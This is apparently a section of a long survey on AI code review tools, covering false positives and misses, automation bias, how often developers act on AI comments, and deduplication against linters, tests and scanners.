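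However, people tend to discover wrong flags much sooner than misses. A developer who checks a wrong flag often finds out within minutes that it was wrong. A miss comes to light only if the fault causes trouble later and somebody remembers that the AI reviewer had passed the code. Misplaced trust in unflagged code can therefore last much longer than misplaced trust in flags.

A clean report is evidence that a change is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on the reviewer's recall. Suppose an AI reviewer reads 1,000 code changes, 100 of which contain a serious fault. It flags 70 of the faulty changes and 45 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 885 changes with a clean report, 30 contain a serious fault, so a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 3.4%.

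Now suppose a person who reads a change carefully finds half its faults, and developers fix every fault that either reviewer finds.

| Who reviews | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| People only | 50 |
| AI reviewer, and people also read the clean changes carefully | 15 |
| AI reviewer, and people skip the clean changes | 30 |

Skipping the clean changes doubles the number of faults that get through, but this is still better than having no AI reviewer. It would be worse if the AI's recall were below 50%, the share of faults that people find by themselves. The figure of 15 is probably optimistic, since it assumes that the faults the AI misses are no harder for people to find than the rest.

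Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. Trębacz and colleagues describe the risk that teams in OpenAI's own deployment could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. OpenAI's preference for precision makes this mistake more tempting. Developers learn that the reviewer's comments are usually right, and may conclude that any code it doesn't comment on is fine. But OpenAI gave up some recall to make the comments that reliable, so a review with no comments should be trusted slightly less than before.

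The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's cloud coding agent writes by itself, which leaves 64% with a clean report. In a test on known bugs, it found fewer in the agent's code than in human-written code. If that holds generally, a clean report is weaker evidence of correctness for the agent's code, which people are least likely to have read closely. Trębacz and colleagues do report, without giving figures, that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes afterwards, which suggests that over-reliance hasn't cancelled out the reviewer's benefit so far.

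In March 2026, Gushchin announced an AI reviewer in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Sashiko uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to read every patch, or proposed change, sent to the main Linux kernel mailing list. By May, developers were disputing whether it could issue a "Reviewed-by" tag, which kernel policy defines as a statement of opinion that a patch is appropriate and has no serious problems left. An objector in the thread *Stop false review statements* argued that a tool cannot hold an opinion and called the tags fake. Such a tag turns the absence of comments into an endorsement that looks the same as one from a person who has studied the patch.

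In another LWN comment, *False positive identification rate*, Paf (2026) says that Sashiko caught about half the bugs in a test on merged patches that developers later had to fix. That is impressive, since human reviewers had missed all of those bugs, but the other half would have passed both the human reviewers and Sashiko.

### Wrong flags that persuade

A developer who believes a wrong flag may change code that was right. In the earlier break-even example, a false alarm wasted only 5 minutes. If developers instead follow 30% of wrong flags, and half of those changes introduce a bug that wastes 120 minutes, the average false alarm wastes 18 minutes. The break-even probability for the serious bug then rises from 12% to 20%.

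iabervon (2026), in the same LWN thread as Paf, raised this about Sashiko. People generally assume that developers fix real bugs and do nothing about invented ones, so that false positives waste time but are safe. If Sashiko caught half the bugs but its other comments led developers to introduce twice as many, it would make the kernel worse. iabervon therefore worries about "overly convincing false positives" as well as noise.

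The extreme case, in which comments introduce two bugs for every one they catch, requires a precision of no more than a third, assuming each wrong comment leads to at most one new bug. Stoakes (2026), a maintainer of the kernel's memory-management code, estimated in an email to the mailing list that about half of Sashiko's individual comments are valid. Suppose that, of 100 comments at that rate, developers follow 45 of the 50 right ones and 15 of the 50 wrong ones, and a third of the needless changes break something. They would fix 45 problems and create 5, which improves the code overall but puts new bugs in places that used to work.

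Paf thought the worry was overblown, having never seen Sashiko be wrong when it said outright that something was a bug. Its weaker comments were hedged. If that is typical, developers could use the wording to decide how much to trust a comment. But personal experience is weak evidence here, because a developer who believed a wrong comment would remember it as correct.

The same problem affects a count by Andrew Morton, who decides which memory-management patches to accept. Morton searched for his own emails that mentioned Sashiko. Patch authors had replied to 22 of them that their patch needed changes, and to 2 that it didn't. Morton called this a very high hit rate, but Stoakes objected that an email counts as a hit if even one of its comments is valid. They could both be right, because if each comment has an even chance of being valid, independently of the others, an email with four comments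 has a 94% chance of containing at least one valid comment. Morton's count also relies on the authors' own judgement, so an author who had changed correct code to satisfy Sashiko would be among the 22.

Morton had said he would not accept patches until their authors had resolved or convincingly refuted every question from Sashiko. Stoakes feared that new engineers would repeatedly rework their patches to fix nonexistent problems until a human reviewer told them to stop. Morton's rule would make that more likely, even when authors suspect a comment is wrong, because refuting it can take an hour of investigation while a harmless-looking change takes a minute.

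In a second email, Stoakes argued that kernel developers give people authority over code because they trust those people's judgement, and that the rule would give Sashiko the same authority before it had earned it. Stoakes wanted maintainers to use Sashiko as a tool and consider only its most serious findings. Gushchin agreed that nobody should have to answer every comment, but thought it reasonable to require answers to the critical and high-severity ones. In the thread about review tags, Tso (2026) said that the developers of the ext4 file system had decided to welcome Sashiko's reports, as kernel developers had once welcomed those from an Intel automated testing service.

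A flag can also be right about the problem and wrong about the remedy. When calvinowens first used Sashiko, it correctly identified an obvious mistake but proposed confusing solutions, "which I allowed to confuse me" (*Neat*, 2026). A measure of calibration would have to score the diagnosis and the remedy separately. calvinowens also often found rejecting false positives a useful exercise, though someone under time pressure might not. pm215 considers false positives a pure loss, because explaining the mistake to a human reviewer would at least teach that person something.

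### People working with an AI critic

An experiment in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives some idea of how well people filter wrong flags. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that points out problems in code written by ChatGPT. To create training examples, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and then rank critiques of the altered code. They also had contractors write critiques, either from scratch or by editing one from CriticGPT. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

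Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. The assisted critiques contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than the unassisted ones. So the contractors removed some of CriticGPT's wrong flags and let others through.

Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. They may have assumed that anything CriticGPT didn't flag was fine, or they may have found nothing to add. McAleese and colleagues observed that contractors working without help made fewer comments in total, so it is hard to say how many of the missing comments they would have made on their own.

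Another of their results shows why persuasion is hard to separate from help. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. CriticGPT probably found real errors, and the answers it flagged were also more likely to contain one. But some contractors may have lowered a rating because the critique sounded convincing, and the comparison can't show how many.

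CriticGPT read short pieces of code and could not see the rest of the program. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, and colleagues say it wasn't suitable for practical deployment. The later reviewer can read the whole codebase, which reduces false alarms, but OpenAI has not said how often developers follow those that remain. Its figure for comments that lead to a code change includes any changes developers made because of a wrong comment.

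### Whether explanations help

An explanation gives the reader something to check, so it could help people tell right flags from wrong ones, but it could also make every flag more convincing. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested three levels of explanation on 34 people who knew Python, including students and professional developers. Each person judged nine real pull requests, each with a recommendation to accept or reject it from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. Three came with the recommendation alone, three added a list of reasons, and three added the reasons and detailed explanations attached to particular pieces of code.

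| What participants saw | Trust, out of 5 | Recommendations followed | Seconds per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% | 164 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% | 148 |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77% | 166 |

Only two differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People trusted the fullest version more than the bare recommendation, and they followed the version with reasons more often than the bare one. The version they said they trusted most was not the one they followed most often, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for measuring how often people follow the recommendations.

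The recommendations always matched what the project had actually decided, so the percentages only measure how often people followed correct advice. The rise from 67% to 89% could mean that the reasons helped people recognise good advice, or that people will follow almost anything that comes with reasons. Suppose people would have followed 40% of wrong recommendations without reasons. If reasons reduced that to 20%, the gap between how often people followed correct and wrong advice would grow from 27 points to 69. If reasons raised it to 62%, the gap would stay at 27, and the reasons would only have increased trust.

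Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations encourage scrutiny, and that the extra disagreement may reflect better-calibrated trust. All the comments questioning the AI's reasoning came from the version with detailed explanations. One participant found the argument plausible but noticed that the recommendation contradicted it, and overruled the recommendation. This was sensible, but if the project's decision is the standard, it led to the wrong answer, as did every other disagreement. If the fall from 89% to 77% is real, more explanation made people less accurate. The same scrutiny might have helped if some of the recommendations had been wrong.

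Many participants probably didn't read everything. The reasons and detailed explanations averaged almost 800 words, which would take over three minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but participants took less than three minutes in total, including any time spent on the code. They could see a detailed explanation only by pointing at the code it belonged to. A programming error also paired some pull requests with some versions more often than intended, so part of the difference may come from the pull requests.

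Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up that would use the same three levels of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations. Measuring how often people accept each kind at each level would show whether explanations widen the gap between the two rates. Until someone runs this study on code review, their results support the claim that explanations raise trust, but not that they improve calibration.

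### Being more careful, and where

An "AI-generated" label is a very general warning that gives readers a reason to be careful but doesn't identify what to look for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool. Different participants saw the same segment with and without the label, so any difference in how they read it came from the label.

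Participants looked at labelled code for longer. On a 6-line segment, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15, and on a more complex 25-line segment it added 15 seconds, or 60%. On very short or simple segments it made hardly any difference. The distance their eyes jumped between resting points, which tends to be shorter in detailed reading, did not change. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time but were no more thorough, although many said they had been.

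That conclusion may be too harsh. Someone who reads a function twice at the same level of detail will make jumps of the same length but may still notice more the second time. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which looking longer at buggy code was associated with finding more bugs. They planted faults in their own files but didn't score whether participants found them, so nobody knows whether the extra seconds helped.

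Trust also affected what people looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its code to have fewer logical errors and concentrated on readability and style, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. If the first group is wrong about where AI makes mistakes, they could spend extra time on a segment and still miss a serious fault.

Developers would like more specific guidance. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), 17 practitioners listed their difficulties with reviewing AI-written changes that span several files, and voted on which were merely annoying and which were dangerous. Trust problems received 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes, and lack of control received the other 5. A recurring complaint was that an AI agent presents every part of a change with the same confidence, so the reviewer has to check all of it closely.

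Seven of the practitioners returned to design a tool that would direct attention to the riskier parts of a change. The tool first gives an overview of the change, then rates each file, and finally divides the change into small groups of related edits. One proposal was to treat a line as riskier if developers have rarely changed it. Another was an AI "judge" that marks parts of the change with red, yellow or green lights.

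Reviewers may rely on a green light, as they may on a clean report, because it contains no warning. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is itself a language model, with the same opacity that made the code hard to trust. They think it can still help direct attention if the tool presents its verdicts as probabilities. The study didn't measure whether reviewers would then look at files marked green.

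Its evidence is a survey of 43 practitioners who watched an animated demonstration of a prototype. Of these, 67% thought the tool would help them judge whether AI-written code was trustworthy, and 52% expected that judgement to take less effort than with their current tools. About a third of respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops, so they may have favoured a design they had helped to create. The survey received 97 responses, but the researchers discarded 54 that appeared to have come from language models.

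## How often people act on AI review comments

Records from working software projects show what developers actually did after an AI reviewer commented. The usual measure is the action rate, the share of flags after which a person changes something. Published rates for AI comments on code range from about 1% to more than 70%. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, which does not necessarily mean they agree with the rest. These figures vary partly because some AI reviewers are much better than others and partly because the figures count different things.

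### What developers write back

CodeRabbit is among the most widely installed AI reviewers on GitHub, a site where programmers host and review code. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), Lin, Liang and colleagues studied how developers in 239 public projects replied to CodeRabbit's comments between September 2023 and September 2025. Of the 31,073 comments that received a reply, developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3%, and referred the other 7.3% to a colleague for discussion.

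| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had deliberately chosen a simpler or weaker design | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The suggestion went beyond the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already fixed or reported the problem | 4.7% |

In one case, CodeRabbit warned of an infinite loop in code that loads pages of results. The developer replied that the loop would end because the server decides whether there is another page. In another, it recommended error handling for a new function, and the developer answered that the prototype wasn't meant to have any. Both count as rejections, but only the first comment was wrong. Developers dismissed about 24% of answered comments as false alarms, so a rejection rate of 56% doesn't imply a precision of 44%.

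Lin and colleagues sorted 297 of the replies by hand and had a language model sort the rest. They instructed the model to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed to act or brought in a colleague, so a reply that only asked CodeRabbit a question would have added to the 56%.

A larger uncertainty comes from the comments that nobody answered. CodeRabbit made 332,693 comments in these projects, and more than 90% of them received no reply. The share that developers accepted could be anywhere from 3.4%, if they ignored all the unanswered comments, to 94%, if they fixed every one without replying. The replies don't narrow this range much, because developers may be more likely to reply when a comment is wrong or interesting enough to discuss.

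### Whether the code changed

OpenAI counts code changes instead of replies. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, often with help from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The rate was 53% for pull requests written by people and 46% for those Codex wrote by itself. The rate may be lower for Codex's code because the comments on it are slightly worse, or because people are less willing to rework code they didn't write. OpenAI doesn't explain how it decided that a change was a response to a comment.

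Two other companies found somewhat lower rates. In 2025 research on its own AI reviewer, the software company Atlassian found that developers resolved between 36% and 43% of comments about readability, bugs and maintainability. They resolved design comments less often, since these tend to require broader changes or more discussion. Google's reviewer checks code against the company's written advice on good practice. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) estimates from later code changes that developers resolved about 40% of its comments.

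Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) report the lowest rates in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* They collected 22,326 comments by 16 AI review tools from 178 projects but measured action on only 4,486, mainly because they excluded comments that weren't in English. One language model judged whether a comment contained a specific suggestion, and another judged whether later edits to the same file carried out at least part of it. A comment counted as unaddressed if nobody edited the file again before the project merged the change, even if the developer had fixed the problem in another file.

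Four tools had enough comments for this analysis. Developers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of each tool's comments, and about 6% overall. In the same projects and periods, they addressed 60% of comments by human reviewers.

That 60% is a useful baseline because people don't act on every human comment either. About a fifth of the human comments contained no specific suggestion, and some of those were just praise. Another 16% contained one that nobody carried out. Among specific suggestions with a clear outcome, developers ignored about 21% of those from people and 91% of those from AI tools.

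Differences in contributors' experience explain little of the gap between how often they act on human and AI suggestions. Human reviewers made most of their suggestions to less experienced contributors, who are also more likely to act on AI comments. But even contributors with no more than 124 earlier commits (saved changes) addressed about 80% of human suggestions and 16% of AI ones. A human reviewer can also withhold approval until the author responds, so ignoring a person may have worse consequences than ignoring a bot.

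The AI tools were also primitive by current standards. Nearly two thirds of the AI comments came from one tool that gave the model only the changed code and asked for a "brief code review". About 40% of its comments made no specific suggestion. Developers addressed 16% of its specific suggestions when projects ran it with GPT-4, compared with 5.5% with the older GPT-3.5. The 6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often developers act on comments from a 2026 reviewer that can search the codebase and run tests.

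### Closed threads and missing complaints

On GitHub, each review comment starts a thread that someone can mark as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used this mark to measure action on 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects. People or agents had resolved 72.9% of the threads started by GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% of those started by Cursor and 54.8% of those started by OpenAI's Codex. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports a similar figure, 73.8%, for an AI reviewer at the appliance maker Beko.

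A closed thread doesn't prove that anyone acted on the comment, since closing it takes one click and requires no change to the code. Some projects block merging a pull request until every thread is closed, which gives developers a reason to close threads they disagree with. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, an AI agent had closed the thread in more than 1,600 cases. An open thread doesn't prove inaction either. The researchers read 470 unresolved threads in which a developer had replied and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them.

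Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) announced a product in which several AI agents look for bugs in a code change, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. Before Anthropic used the system internally, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, and now 54% do. This share would rise even if engineers ignored every comment, so it doesn't show how often they act on them.

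Engineers at Anthropic marked under 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. The rest include findings they fixed and any they skipped, postponed or disbelieved without saying so. Anthropic concludes that its engineers "largely agree" with the reviewer, but it doesn't report how many findings they marked as correct or how many led to a change.

Google's developers gave explicit feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, on only about 10% of its AI reviewer's comments. If Anthropic's engineers gave feedback at the same rate, and marked 1% of all findings as incorrect, they would have rejected one in ten of the findings they judged. Nobody outside the company knows their actual rate of feedback, so the published figure can't establish that Anthropic's reviewer is very precise. The reviewer may well be, since it reports an average of 7.5 findings on changes of over 1,000 lines and engineers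 would presumably complain if most were wrong.

### How one set of comments can produce all these rates

Different measures of the same reviewer can disagree widely. In an invented example, a reviewer leaves 100 comments, 60 of which identify a real problem. Developers change the code near 53 of the 100 comments. Of those changes, 38 properly fix the problem, 5 fix part of it, 6 are needless changes prompted by wrong comments, and 4 are made for unrelated reasons. Developers also close 73 threads, reply to 11 comments and mark one as incorrect.

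| What the study counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Replies that accept the comment | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Problems properly fixed | 38 of 100 (38%) |
| Comments followed by a nearby code change | 53 of 100 (53%) |
| Threads closed | 73 of 100 (73%) |
| Comments not marked as incorrect | 99 of 100 (99%) |

None of these rates equals the comments' 60% precision. The replies come closest to the number of problems fixed, but only by chance, because developers in the example could just as easily have accepted 9 of the 11.

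The share of comments followed by a change to the file can be much larger than the share whose suggestions are carried out. For the most successful tool in Sun and colleagues' study, developers edited, renamed or deleted the file after 47% of comments, but carried out at least part of the suggestion after only 19%. Counting any later change to the file as action would have more than doubled the reported rate.

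Even an edit that responds to the comment may not fix the bug. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The programmer reformats the line, which makes GitHub label the comment as outdated although the function behaves as before. A second edit makes the function reject negative numbers, but it still accepts zero. A third moves the check to another function and corrects it. Later, someone changes that other function, and the code accepts zero again.

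Counting changed lines would show a success after the first edit. A test of the reviewer's own example, −3, would pass after the second edit and would still pass after the bug had partly returned. The function is correct only after the third edit. Alenezi built a set of 441 such problems in small programs and followed them through successive versions. Treating an outdated comment as resolved gave the wrong answer for 73% of the versions in which the problem remained. Because the programs were artificial, this percentage doesn't measure how often the error happens in real projects.

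A high action rate can also mean that the comments are easy to act on. Developers might act on nearly all the comments from a reviewer that reports only spelling mistakes in documentation, while a reviewer that reports subtle security flaws might have a lower rate and prevent far more damage. An action rate counts every comment equally, whereas OpenAI's formula for the value of a comment weighs the damage avoided against the effort of checking.

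The problem gets worse if a company trains its reviewer to raise the action rate. Lin and colleagues trained small language models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject, so that a filter could hide them. The best model caught 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it picked out had been rejected. If 56% of comments are rejected, as in the full dataset, the filter would also hide about half of the comments that developers would have accepted or discussed. It would learn to hide some correct comments too, since 42% of the rejections were over design or taste. The action rate among the remaining comments would rise, but developers would fix fewer problems.

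### Whether noise makes people abandon changes

Some researchers look at whether the whole pull request was merged. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,109 pull requests written by AI coding agents. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only automated reviewers had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Projects closed 98 of the automated-only pull requests without merging them, and in 60% of those, no more than 30% of the comments counted as "signal". Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment.

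This doesn't follow, because they didn't measure the comments on the 127 merged pull requests in the same group. If 60% of those had equally noisy comments, noise would have no connection with abandonment.

Their definition of signal is also questionable. A comment could count as signal only if it contained a word from a list covering topics such as crashes, security, performance or architecture. The researchers checked the comments that matched, but a comment such as "this returns the wrong total when the basket is empty" might contain none of these words and count as noise.

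Some of the 13 "code review agents" are conventional scanners, which search code for known patterns. One of these, the bot that posts GitHub's own security scans, commented on 36 of the 98 closed pull requests, more than any other reviewer. Its comments are not evidence about language models, whatever they show about noise.

The pull requests with automated comments probably differed from those with human comments before anyone reviewed them. A bot comments on whatever it has been set up to review, whereas a person who comments has decided that the change is worth a look. The automated-only group therefore includes changes that no maintainer wanted or noticed. Where people and bots both commented, projects merged between 61% and 68% of pull requests, with a slightly higher rate when bots outnumbered people (63%) than when the numbers were equal (61%). This fits the idea that human interest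 in a change matters more than the amount of automated comment on it.

Merge rate is also an odd measure of a reviewer's quality, because it falls when an AI reviewer correctly finds a fatal flaw and the author abandons the change.

Chowdhury and colleagues plot the share of comments that are signal against the number of comments on each closed pull request. The best scores cluster at one to three comments, but chance would produce this cluster even if reviewers who commented more did not make worse comments. If every comment has a 30% chance of being signal, a pull request with one comment gets a perfect score 30% of the time, while one with four comments gets it less than 1% of the time, because all four have to be signal. The worst scores also occur at one comment and upwards, and the researchers say that the number of comments alone does not determine their quality.

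### An experiment with a control group

None of the code review studies so far can show how many changes the comments caused. Developers revise their code anyway and would have found some of the problems themselves. To measure the comments' effect, researchers need a comparable group that received no comments.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR, a large AI conference where researchers review one another's papers. The experiment randomly assigned about half of 44,831 reviews to receive comments from an AI system. Most comments asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific. Others pointed out that the paper already answered a reviewer's question, or that a remark was unprofessional. Only the reviewers and the conference's chairs could see the comments, and reviewers could ignore them.

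Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that actually received AI feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. So roughly a third of the updates that followed AI feedback might have happened without it. If the same were true of OpenAI's reviewer, its comments would have caused changes about 35% of the time rather than 53%, although the share could easily be higher or lower for code review.

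The difference of 17 percentage points slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out two kinds of reviews that the control group still includes. The AI system sent no feedback on 2,692 reviews that it considered good already, and 829 others received none because the feedback failed quality checks. A stricter comparison includes every review assigned to feedback. Assuming that none of those 3,521 reviews were updated, reviewers still updated 22.4% of the assigned reviews, so the assignment raised the rate by at least 13 points, which is strong evidence that AI comments can change what people do.

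Whether the changes improved the reviews is less certain. Two AI researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 updated reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these from reviews where the reviewer had used most of the feedback, so the result doesn't cover updates in general. Some changes were superficial. In one case that the study counted as successful feedback, a reviewer had criticised a paper for testing its method on only one kind of visual task. The AI system suggested asking how the method might work on others, and the reviewer pasted its two example questions into the review word for word.

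Reviewers acted on about 18% of the individual comments, while 26.6% of reviewers updated something. Those who received fewer comments tended to use a larger share of them. This resembles the effect of volume in the hospital studies, but the researchers randomised only whether a review got feedback, not how many comments it received. Reviews with more problems received more comments, and the reviewers who wrote them may have been less careful or less interested to begin with.

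The experiment tested comments on people's prose, where a correction takes a minute and cannot break anything. A similar experiment on code would be harder to run, but a company could withhold a random selection of minor AI comments and check how often developers fix the problems anyway.

### Twice as much code, with no higher share of reverts

More faulty code might get through if developers ignore many AI comments and reviewers approve more changes without comment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the most pessimistic version of this prediction. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 44 pull requests a month on average, up from 21 in early 2025, and about 90% of the company's pull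 requests carried a label attributing them to AI.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed grew from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human comments on the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, people wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, before projects used AI agents. For pull requests without detectable AI use, the figure was 46%. If changes have become longer, the extra lines may explain some of the fall, rather than less careful reading.

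The steady revert rate suggests that AI review and the remaining human review together prevented a sudden collapse in quality. It doesn't show that developers acted on the AI reviewer's comments, which He and colleagues didn't measure. The revert rate is also a crude measure of quality, because developers often fix a bug with a new change instead of reversing the old one. Using a single model, He and colleagues estimated that pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold overall and 2.6-fold for those that fix bugs. They couldn't tell whether these fixed old bugs or bugs in the new AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same codebase than with a new feature, but He and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

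The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, so if the share of bad changes stays the same, its engineers have about three times as many bad changes to deal with.

### What a good measure would record

A better measure would include every comment the AI reviewer made, even those nobody answered, and record whether the person opened each one, how long they spent on it and what they decided. The decision needs more than two categories because an action rate counts "wrong", "right but not worth fixing", "right but fixed later" and "already known" all as failures, though each has different implications for the AI reviewer.

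Somebody other than the author then has to judge whether the comment was right. This takes a lot of time, but a random sample is enough. If independent engineers spent 30 minutes on each of 200 comments, they could estimate precision to within about 7 percentage points in 100 hours. A company could use the same sample to measure how often people follow wrong comments, which is also needed to assess trust calibration and is missing from all the deployment figures.

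To show that a problem is gone, the measure would need a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, and a record of which version of the code passed. Alenezi proposes rerunning the test whenever someone changes code that it depends on. In the artificial programs, this procedure wrongly reported 11% to 13% of remaining problems as resolved, because a test written from a comment may cover only part of the problem. The procedure works better for bugs with a clear correct behaviour than for complaints about design.

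Finally, a company could measure how many fixes the comments cause by delaying a random half of the less serious ones until just before the merge. Suppose developers fix 45% of the problems in comments they see immediately, and 15% of the problems in delayed comments before they see them. The comments then account for 30 percentage points, and developers would have found the other 15 themselves. Because the delayed comments still appear before the merge, the experiment wouldn't let known bugs through.

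## Duplicate flags and overlap with linters, tests and scanners

Developers gain little from a correct flag about a problem they already know of. Most projects run several automatic checks on every code change, with or without an AI reviewer. A linter compares the code with fixed rules on style and common mistakes. A type checker finds values of the wrong kind, such as text where the program needs a number. Projects may also use security scanners, as well as tests that compare the code's results with the expected ones.

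Redundant flags arise in four ways. An AI reviewer may flag something a deterministic check has already reported, such as an unused variable. Several AI reviewers may report the same problem. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system where this can easily happen, because up to seven specialised reviewers read each change. A single reviewer may also repeat a flag every time the developer revises the code. Finally, a reviewer may flag one mistake at every place it affects, such as a badly chosen variable name at each of its 30 occurrences.

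A flag for an unused variable adds nothing if the linter has already reported it. If one mistake affects several places, it is useful to list them all, but in a single flag. Agreement between reviewers can make a flag more credible, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

### How much overlap there is

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how much AI review output repeats what linters, tests or scanners report. The nearest figure is the 4.7% of rejected CodeRabbit comments that concerned problems already fixed or reported, but it doesn't measure overlap with linters. According to Lin and colleagues, CodeRabbit reads the output of more than 25 linters and scanners before it comments. Some of its comments may therefore restate linter results, and the 4.7% figure excludes any that developers acted on, because it covers only rejected comments.

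A company could measure the overlap by running its linters and its AI reviewer separately on a few hundred changes and counting the matching findings. The overlap is probably largest for formatting, where an AI reviewer has the least to add. *Checkstyle+* (2025) cites a comparison on Python and Java code in which linters were generally more accurate, especially on formatting and other rule-based checks, but language models did better when a style rule depended on context.

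Better figures exist for how much AI reviews overlap. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 20 public codebases for bugs and ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ten times. On average, 57% of one run's findings also appeared in another run. Merging duplicates reduced the ten runs' findings from 27,737 to 7,472, so about 73% of the unmerged list was repetition.

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,269 real code reviews that had gone through several rounds. Of the models' false positives, 32.5% were defects that the developer had already fixed and the model flagged again as new. The models also had to classify each defect they found as new, still open, resolved or reopened. The most accurate model was right about 80% of the time and the least accurate 44%. In about 60% of the errors, the model labelled a known defect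 as new. The best current models are newer than all of those tested and may repeat themselves less.

Repeated flags also take up time between rounds of review. In *Bugbot drip-feeds issues across rounds instead of surfacing all findings at once*, a user of Cursor's AI reviewer, Bugbot, describes a pull request that took nine rounds where two or three would have been enough. Each round meant waiting five to ten minutes and then sorting the new comments from duplicates of old ones.

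### A deduplication pipeline

Deduplication means merging or removing flags about a problem that the reader has already heard of. A pipeline that deals with all four kinds of redundancy could work like this:

```
results  = run linter, type checker, tests and scanners on the change
findings = AI reviewers read the change and the results

for each finding:
    drop it if a result has the same file, overlapping lines and the same rule

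groups = put findings that describe the same problem together
groups = join groups that a single fix would resolve

for each group:
    skip it if a developer has dismissed it
        and the code it concerns has not changed since
    otherwise show one flag with
        the root cause, every place affected,
        the reviewers that found it and the original findings
```

Deterministic checks run first because they take little compute and give the same answer every time. If the code doesn't compile, an AI review can wait until it does.

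The AI reviewers then receive the results so that they can leave those problems out. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its AI reviewer, includes sample instructions not to report "Anything CI already enforces: lint, formatting, type errors". CI, or continuous integration, runs automatic checks on each change. The production system in *Grounded AI for Code Review* (2025) instead gives a language model each finding from the deterministic checks, along with the rule and the line, and has the model explain it. The developer gets one comment with a reason instead of a bare warning and a separate AI comment.

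Models can take scanner warnings too seriously. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), models revised their own code in response to warnings from a security scanner. In one test, 39% to 52% of the working programs that the scanner flagged were secure. In 79 of 83 cases in another test, the models removed a network setting that the task required, although the prompt told them to put the task first. A model that only reviews code can't break it directly, but it could pass on a false alarm with a persuasive explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that a review system guided by scanner warnings did worse than one without them for all six models tested, although the two systems also differed in other ways.

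A simple program can drop AI findings that match a result from a deterministic tool. It should compare the rule as well as the location, because the same line can both exceed the linter's length limit and send a password unencrypted.

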